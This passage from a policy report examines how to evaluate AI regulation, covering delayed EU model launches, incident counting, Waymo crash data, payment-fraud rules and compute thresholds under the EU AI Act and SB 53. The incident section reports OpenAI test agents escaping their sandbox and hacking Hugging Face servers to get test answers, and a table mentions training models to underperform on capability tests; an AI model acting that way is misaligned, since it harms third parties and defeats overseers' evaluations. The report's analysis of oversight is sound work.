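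### AI models and features held back from Europe

The fullest evidence on AI concerns late launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research institute GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU got 11% of them later than the US or not at all, and the UK 7%. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any model.

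The number of delayed models is a poor measure of how much Europeans missed. The EU lacked the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the web app there 71 days late, though developers could build on it from the same day as in the US. Meta had the most delays, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. Models can also be missing in Europe for reasons other than European rules. GovAI notes that Anthropic pulled its Fable model, and the restricted version of its Mythos model, because of US export controls.

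GovAI's data cover four large American companies, so they cannot show whether a European startup dropped a model because of the rules. GovAI also inferred the causes from public sources, and companies have reasons to blame regulators publicly.

Companies are often vague about which law is responsible. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama model, which would handle text, images and audio, in the EU. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) gives the reason in its title. Luo, a reporter for the news site BTW, linked the decision to the difficulty of training on European data under the GDPR. Meta still planned to release a text-only model in the EU and the full model in the UK, which has nearly the same data protection law. In June 2024 the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram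 posts, as Tech Monitor reported, and Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. The assistant reached the EU in March 2025.

Outsiders can also blame the wrong law. When a new ChatGPT voice feature was missing from the EU in 2024, the press pointed to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and education, which made the connection doubtful. OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October, more than three months before the ban applied.

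### Telling three laws apart

Besides the GDPR and the AI Act, companies most often blame the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. All three apply to the same companies in the same countries, and an assistant that reads a user's messages may raise questions under each. Comparing the EU with the US therefore measures the combined effect of the three laws.

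Comparing the EU with the UK helps a little in identifying which law delayed a model, because the UK has a law much like the GDPR but neither the AI Act nor the DMA. If a model is late in both places, data protection is the most likely legal cause. If it is late only in the EU, any of the three laws could be responsible. GovAI thinks delays differ between the EU and the UK probably because EU regulators enforced data protection more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

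The AI Act has also had little time to have an effect. Its rules for general-purpose models covered only ten months of GovAI's data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, makes a similar point about the DMA, whose enforcement began in 2023. She expects any harm from either law to appear in later years.

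Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, is the clearest case from 2026. Apple announced in June, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get the assistant with the next version of their software, but that Macs and Vision Pro headsets there would. The GDPR and the AI Act apply equally to an assistant on a Mac and one on an iPhone, so the difference points to the DMA, which puts extra duties on Apple's phone and tablet software.

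It is harder to say whether the DMA forced the delay. In ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple said that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give rival assistants direct access to user data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that this delay had no timeline. The features Apple held back earlier reached EU iPhones in 2025. iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) shows that the two sides were still trying to end the standoff at the start of July.

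Apple has an interest in blaming the DMA whether or not the DMA is at fault. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, an article on a German Apple news site, reports that critics see the announcement as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU. A company loses almost nothing by complaining publicly or threatening to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and within days said that it had no plans to do so. Withholding a feature is better evidence because the company gives up some sales, though Apple can still sell iPhones. A company that leaves gives up all its revenue there, so it must expect staying to be worse. Even then, regulators learn only that the rule costs the company more than the market is worth to it. Users may have lost much more than that or hardly anything, depending on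 what else they can buy.

### Comparing affected and unaffected products

To separate a rule's effect from everything else that happens at the same time, a regulator can compare products that the rule covers with similar products that it does not cover, before and after it takes effect. Suppose that companies launch these numbers of AI tools in the EU each year (the figures are invented):

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
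|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools, which the rule covers | 200 | 140 | −30% |
| Payroll tools, which it does not cover | 300 | 270 | −10% |

The number of hiring tools fell by 60, and the rule probably accounts for 40 of that fall. Payroll tools, which the rule did not cover, fell by 10%, so hiring tools would probably have fallen from 200 to 180 anyway. This estimate assumes that both kinds of tool would have followed the same trend without the rule.

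Kesler, one of the economists who studied the GDPR and apps, used this kind of comparison to study Apple's rule restricting tracking across apps. The rule did not apply on Google Play, so apps there could serve as the control group. Many people in advertising had expected the rule to push developers from advertising to charging users. PPC Land reported in 2026 that the rule raised the likelihood that an Apple app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000.

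The AI Act leaves no exempt hiring tools to compare with, but systems just outside its high-risk list can stand in for a control group, which the GDPR did not offer. The high-risk rules also start applying to listed uses such as hiring in December 2027, eight months before they apply to safety parts of regulated products. During those eight months, the safety parts can serve as a comparison for the listed uses, provided the makers of those parts haven't already begun to adjust.

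Companies may also react to the rule in ways that distort the comparison. If developers switch from hiring tools to payroll tools to avoid the rule, the number of payroll tools rises and the rule looks more harmful than it is. If cautious companies treat payroll tools as high-risk too, the numbers of both fall and the rule looks less harmful than it is. The most serious problem is that companies may react before the rule takes effect. The number of new apps on both Google's and Apple's stores had begun to fall before the GDPR took effect. The EU's high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, so some companies may have dropped hiring tools in 2024 or 2025, and a baseline from 2027 would miss those tools. A better baseline would come from before the Act, pieced together from old product lists and archived websites.

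If a company that sells software for reading employees' moods, which the AI Act bans, leaves the EU, the ban has worked as intended. Researchers should count exits from banned uses as harm prevented. A ban may be causing problems when products it does not cover also disappear. If OpenAI had kept its voice feature out of the EU for fear of the ban on inferring emotions at work, users at home would have lost a lawful product, and clearer guidance would have been a better remedy than a narrower ban.

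## Incident rates: counting harm and knowing what the count means

Cost figures and lost products are evidence that a rule may be too strict. Evidence that it is too lax comes mostly from incidents, events in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things: how often people use the systems, how often a use goes wrong, and what share of the failures is reported. To estimate how often a use goes wrong, a regulator needs a definition of an incident, a count of recorded incidents, a measure of use to divide by, and a rough estimate of the share reported.

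Take a rule that works well. The figures here are invented:

| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Share reported | 25% | 75% |
| Recorded incidents (average) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Uses (millions) | 10 | 20 |
| True incidents per million uses | 2 | 0.5 |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The rule halved the number of incidents, but the recorded number rose by half, so an official who saw only that figure would conclude that the rule had failed. Dividing incidents by use helps, but the recorded rate still fell by only 25%, while the true rate fell by 75%. This mismatch is likely with AI laws in particular, because the law that sets the safety requirements often also creates the duty to report incidents.

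### Counts taken from the news

Two public databases collect AI incidents from press reports. The AI Incident Database is run by a nonprofit. People submit articles to it, and editors check them and group those about the same event. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to find incidents in the news. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the monitor recorded 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025, but cautions that such databases are neither complete nor verified.

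That is about 223 a month, so the OECD's monitor recorded roughly as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database did in a year. Both cover the whole world and start from press reports, so most of the gap must come from how each one defines and finds incidents. Neither total is therefore much use as a measure of how much harm AI does.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Journalists write more about AI than they did in 2023, so some of the 56% increase would have appeared even if AI had become no more harmful. They are also more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a celebrity than a benefits system that wrongly turns down 40 people in a small town. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which the regulator cannot observe what companies' systems can really do, and so acts on public test scores, incident reports and media coverage.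 Real regulators are in much the same position, so their evidence also depends on which harms journalists choose to cover.

Press databases are better at showing that a type of harm exists than at measuring how often it occurs. One well-documented case is enough to show lawmakers that they overlooked something, even if nobody knows what share of cases the press missed.

### Reports that companies have to make

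Mandatory reports should be more complete, but the definition of a reportable incident can be so narrow that few events qualify. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds. The first is when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The law also covers some dangerous deception by models, but only when it happens outside testing.

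The first big case under this definition came in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own, used a software flaw to get onto the internet. They then broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to find the test answers. Around 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the agents had been taking a test.

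The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to publish it. *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (CBS News) covers six more cases that the company disclosed later. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. The court has yet to test that claim. The number of incidents at this one company is zero, seven or more than 80, depending on who is counting and what they include.

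Mission Local reports that OpenAI let outside researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular behavior in May. A review of a longer period would probably find more.

California is likely to record many more incidents, whether or not AI gets more dangerous. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, after what it described as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. OpenAI has also said that four outside evaluators will monitor its systems during testing before release, so it should miss fewer incidents. Both changes are sensible and raise the share of incidents reported, as in the table above. If the state widens the definition of an incident, it could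 also keep publishing the count under the old definition for a few years, so that people can tell how much of any increase comes from the new definition.

SB 53 has other gaps as a source of statistics. The law, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each report has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers don't have to report how much the model is used, so the state will know how many incidents were reported but not how many tasks they came from. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish an anonymized summary every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section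 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists none as filed.

Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal that Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but few of them could know what happens inside a developer's test environment.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so the law aims to produce evidence for later legislation. That is a reasonable goal for a first law, but it works only if the evidence arrives, and the report says California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

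The EU chose a wider definition. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, whether an AI system causes them "directly or indirectly". DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025. Another law firm, Hunton, reports that the draft's examples of a malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime.

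Violations of fundamental rights are the most ambitious category to include in incident reporting and probably the hardest to count. If a hiring tool marks women down, its provider must report it, but the provider may not know, the employer may not have checked, and the applicants have only a rejection email. Two providers with equally biased tools could file very different numbers of reports, and the one that tests more carefully would look worse.

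Article 73 has produced no useful figures yet. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so the first full year of reports cannot end before late 2028. As act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Act separately requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. That protection should make companies more willing to report.

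### Estimating what nobody reported

Regulators can estimate what share of incidents is reported by comparing two separate lists of incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose that a press database contains 60 incidents involving one kind of AI system, that companies reported 40 to the authorities, and that 12 appear on both lists. The press found 12 of the 40 incidents that companies reported, which is 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, the true total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200, and the two lists together contain only 88 of them.

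This assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. With AI it probably does, because deaths get into the newspapers and also trigger reports, while less noticeable errors do neither. That makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate of 200 too low. Random inspections of companies' logs would be a better check, because the inspector chooses what to look at.

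### How big a fall has to be before anyone can see it

Incident counts vary by chance even when authorities learn of every incident. Suppose they do, and a rule halves the risk, so that the expected number of incidents falls from 20 in the year before the rule to 10 in the year after. A statistician would usually accept a fall in the count as real only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

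If there are 30 incidents over the two years and the rule had no effect, each is equally likely to fall in either year. The chance that ten or fewer fall in the second year is then 4.9%, so ten is the cutoff for statistical significance at the 5% level. If the rule instead halved the risk, an average of ten of the 30 would fall in the second year, so about half of all evaluations would find no significant effect.

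With two years on each side, the expected numbers are 40 and 20, and the cutoff for a total of 60 is 23. If the rule halves the risk, the expected count is now three below the cutoff, and the test detects the fall roughly 80% of the time, but regulators have to wait two more years for the result. If authorities hear of only a quarter of incidents, the expected numbers for the one-year test are five and 2.5, and it detects the fall about one time in eight.

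The real odds are worse for AI because the calculation treats incidents as independent. Thousands of companies may build on the same model, so a single fault in it can cause 15 incidents in a week. Such clusters make counts vary more from year to year, so a fall must be larger to stand out. A finding of "no significant change in incidents" is therefore weak evidence that a rule does nothing. Lawmakers who plan to review a law after two years should work out beforehand how large an effect they could detect by then.

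When no failures have occurred in n uses, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, because a failure rate of 3/n would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. A medical tool with no failures in 3,000 uses could still fail as often as once in every 1,000.

For rare catastrophes, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, ten years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 3 in 10. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, a regulator would have to observe 3,000 years without a disaster, and the systems would have to stay the same throughout. But developers replace their models every few months. For this kind of harm, regulators have to rely on near misses and tests, which is one reason the Hugging Face attack matters even though it injured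 nobody.

### Automated vehicles

Incident rates work best for cars, because companies know how many miles their cars drive. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA publishes the reports but warns that several may describe the same crash and that it has not adjusted the figures for miles driven, so a company with many cars will look more dangerous than one with few. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the reporting rules for minor crashes, which makes it harder to compare the years before and after.

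Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. A later company update, covering 96 million miles up to June 2025, put the reduction in crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse at 91%.

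Waymo's mileage is well established, but the human crash rate is harder to measure. Waymo has to report even small crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss 32% of crashes with injuries, which implies that the true human rate for these crashes is 47% higher than the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo's researchers adjust for this, and their result depends partly on the size of the adjustment. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, so some of the safety difference credited to the software may come from the car. The human average also includes drunk drivers. A passenger who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi might prefer a comparison with sober professionals, which would be less favorable to Waymo.

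None of these objections seems large enough to wipe out a gap of 80% or 90% in injuries. For deaths, though, Waymo's 96 million miles are too few to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, even with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that this would take 275 million miles without a death, because human drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

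Crash rates also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents didn't raise the injury rate.

A regulator can't tell from a low crash rate whether the rules are right, because Waymo might drive just as safely under looser ones. California requires several permits before a company can carry paying passengers without a driver, and Arizona requires much less. Comparing crashes per mile in the two states would be informative but incomplete, because a company that has to satisfy California may drive the same way in Arizona.

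### A rule that adjusts to the measured rate

EU payment law shows what regulators can do once they have a rate they trust. When someone in the EU pays by card online, the payment provider normally has to make the customer prove who they are in two ways, for example with a password and a code on their phone. The checks prevent fraud but annoy customers, some of whom give up on the purchase. Since 2019 the EU has let providers skip them for payments that look low-risk, up to an amount that depends on the provider's own fraud rate:

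| Provider's card fraud rate | Largest payment without the extra check |
|---|---|
| At most 0.13% | €100 |
| At most 0.06% | €250 |
| At most 0.01% | €500 |

The rate is the value of fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days divided by the value of all remote card payments in that time, including those the provider checked. A provider that handles €1 billion of these payments in that time and loses €500,000 to fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it can skip the checks on payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €1 million, the rate is 0.1% and the limit falls to €100.

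A provider whose rate exceeds the threshold for a payment range must immediately tell its national authority and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that range until it has spent one quarter back under the threshold. Auditors check the calculation. This allows stricter treatment of careless providers without a new law or any effect on careful ones.

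The thresholds can be this fine because there are so many frauds to count. If the average fraudulent payment is €100, a loss of €500,000 comes from 5,000 frauds, and chance would change that count by only about 1.4% from one quarter to the next. With 20 incidents a year, chance changes the count by about 22%.

The data on the checks are encouraging. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (2024) jointly reported total payment fraud losses of €4.3 billion in 2022 and €2.0 billion in the first half of 2023. Payments with the extra check had lower fraud rates than those without, especially for cards. Card fraud was ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the checks may not apply. Payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. Many fraudsters have also adapted by persuading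 customers to approve the payment themselves, which an extra check does little to stop.

Few AI harms come close to these conditions. A cardholder can see a strange payment on the statement and has good reason to report it, because the bank will usually refund it. The provider already records every payment, so the total needed to calculate a fraud rate is available, and the harm is measured in money, so nobody needs to argue about its size. A job applicant rejected by an AI tool has no similar way to notice an error or incentive to report it, and the employer may not record how many people the tool assessed. Regulators and companies would also disagree about how to weigh one unfair rejection against another.

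AI agents may be the most promising place to start, because their developers can log every task and it is fairly clear when an agent has connected to a server it was told to leave alone. California could ask developers for the number of tasks and incidents, and inspectors could check a random sample of logs to estimate how many incidents the developers missed. Tying a company's obligations to its incident rate would be riskier than it is with payments, because the company controls both the logs and the search for failures. A developer could lower its rate by no longer looking for incidents, while a payment provider that ignores fraud still hears about it from customers.

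## Whether the rule still covers the right AI systems

Incidents and costs are evidence about the systems a rule covers, but over time a rule may also stop covering the systems its makers had in mind, even if its text doesn't change. Laws on the most powerful AI models are especially prone to this because they define those models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk, one serious enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

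Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and because the models trained with the most compute have generally been the most capable. That link is weakening as developers' budgets grow, which pushes ordinary models over the threshold, and as training methods improve, which lets strong models stay under it.

### The same line two years later

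Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

The calculation assumes that the sixfold rate continues, that every developer has the better methods, and that test scores track the abilities lawmakers worry about, such as helping someone build a weapon. The assumption that every developer has the better methods is the weakest, since companies keep many of their methods secret. Methods may also have improved faster than sixfold, because that rate is based on outsiders' estimates of how much compute companies used, which could be too high for recent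 models.

AI companies' computing budgets are also growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. These figures are company totals, so spending on single training runs may have grown more slowly.

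Two invented developers show how one threshold can become too strict and too lax at once:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Two years old | New |
| Operations used | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Operations needed with the old methods | 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Above California's line? | Yes | No |

B's model is equivalent to one that would have taken nine times as much compute to train as A's, yet SB 53 covers only A's. Raising the compute threshold to exempt A's model would still leave B's uncovered.

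Whether the rule is too strict for A depends on why lawmakers set the threshold. If defenses have improved, an ability that was alarming two years ago may be harmless now, and A's paperwork may no longer protect anyone. But if a model that can help make a biological weapon is equally dangerous in any year, the threshold should fall as methods improve. If it fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^22 in five years, which is within reach of many university departments. The law would then cover many small developers, and sparing them was a main reason for using a compute threshold.

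### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so the best evidence of drift came from a company that disclosed its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

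According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training after the main run. SB 53 also counts that training. Its definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original run.

A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is therefore not a frontier model in California, and Anthropic does not have to publish the transparency report that, according to National Law Review, SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. Anthropic probably remains under the law, though. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model as a "frontier developer", and it places the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on those with annual revenue above $500 million,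 which Anthropic far exceeds. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the compute threshold and that several of its Opus models are below it. The law leaves a bigger gap for a company with equally good methods but no model above the threshold, because SB 53 would not apply to it at all.

The disclosure changes less in the EU, where the line is 10^25 operations. A model that took fewer than 10^26 may still be over that line, and some Claude models probably are. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a line at 10^25 might bring more Claude models under regulation. A model under the EU's line still has to meet the duties for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, but its provider does not automatically have to assess and reduce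 systemic risks.

McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for SB 53 not covering the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The threshold is at most part of the explanation, because the attack also fell outside the law's narrow definition of an incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes a further gap. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security. Lowering the threshold would not have closed either gap.

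Published counts of models above each threshold are old and uncertain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These figures all rely on outsiders' estimates of compute, which Kaplan says were typically too high for Claude. Nesov, for example, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models, and he halved his estimate of the computing power behind them after the disclosure.

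### Other tests and how companies could game them

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider three practical questions when it reviews the definitions: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on the first two. The December disclosure suggests that it does badly on the third, since people who study the matter closely got Anthropic's figures wrong. The alternatives have different weaknesses:

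| Test | Known before training? | Can outsiders check? | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only with company records | Use a large unreleased model to train a smaller one |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Train the model to do badly on the tests |
| Revenue | Mostly | Yes, from audited accounts | Put off charging customers |
| Research spending | Mostly | Partly | Have a partner pay for it |
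| Designation by an authority | No | Yes, if the authority publishes its reasons | Withhold evidence or go to court |

The definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53 does not mention compute spent on a different model. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house and uses its answers to train a smaller one for sale. The company is a frontier developer, but it owes no transparency report on the model it sells. The EU AI Act's recitals narrow this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Compute totals also depend on the number format. SB 53 counts every operation equally, but Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with one 8-bit format as with a common 16-bit one. Two companies could use the same chips for the same time and report very different totals.

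Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and McCandlish argues that regulators should look at abilities as well as the size of a training run. But the developer learns the result only after it has built the model, which may already be dangerous inside the company. Measuring ability during training would partly solve this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits that depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, such as how to write code, so a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference in the second stage.

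Tests of a company's size are easy to check, but they can miss a startup with billions in funding and no customers that builds a dangerous model. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that a Michigan bill and an early version of New York's RAISE bill used spending instead. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists company value, capital raised, research spending, revenue, staff and compute. A long list is harder to evade if meeting one test is enough, but it would also cover large companies whose models are harmless. A fixed dollar threshold, such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue, also covers more companies as the industry grows. Legislators had already raised that threshold from $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*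 reports a worry that any fixed threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there.

Nobody has measured how AI companies behave near such a cliff. The most relevant evidence is a simulation by He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned by trial and error what paid best and sometimes copied more profitable competitors. He ran each type of regulation 30 times for 240 rounds and averaged the last 30% of the rounds:

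| Type of regulation | Firms just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, limit and audits adjusted to harm and crowding | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| The same with partly random audits and a harm trigger | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Adjusting a precise rule reduced harm a little, but about as many firms crowded near the limit. The last design did better without a larger audit budget. Its harm trigger let the regulator step in on signs of actual harm, even if a firm was inside the limit. In a smaller set of runs by He, removing the trigger raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element raised it only to 0.179.

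He chose the costs and harms instead of measuring them, and assumed that strategies close to the limit save money and do more damage. The simulation can therefore show that gaming follows from those assumptions, but not how common it is. It includes no courts or lobbyists, and it is not about AI or compute. The vague rule's low harm score is a poor argument for vagueness, because the simulation leaves out differences in firms' legal advice and therefore the uneven compliance that unclear wording can cause.

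Still, the simulation gives reason to doubt that moving a compute threshold will be enough. A power to regulate any model that behaves dangerously, regardless of its compute, would be a better equivalent of the harm trigger.

### Who can move the line

The EU and California give this power to very different bodies:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The Legislature, by passing a new law |
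| Can an authority add a model below the line? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer argue that a model above the line is an exception? | Yes | No |
| Threshold changed so far? | No | No |

The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends set parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. This lets it deal with a strong model that used little compute without burdening every other developer. These powers are separate from the general reviews that Article 112 requires.

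California's Legislature kept the power to change SB 53's definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust them, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency update its definition every year by regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake. The first update under SB 1047 would have been due by 1 January 2027, the same deadline as the department's first recommendations, so the earlier bill might not have changed the definition any sooner.

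When SB 53 passed, lawyers expected its threshold of 10^26 training operations to cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the law's yearly review as a guard against "scope creep" as more models cross the threshold. The California Legislature also considered the opposite problem, stating in *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

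Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a compute line of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish says would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors. At a sixfold gain each year, this tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress, roughly the time since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Legislature would have to repeat the cut every 15 months to keep the line at the same level of ability. The California governor's November proposals go further by including baseline standards for all AI companies. These would make the compute line less important, but they could also impose costs on small developers that SB 53 was written to spare.

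The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no recommendations filed by the Department of Technology. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. California's decision will matter elsewhere too, because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

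## Lawsuits, complaints and enforcement records

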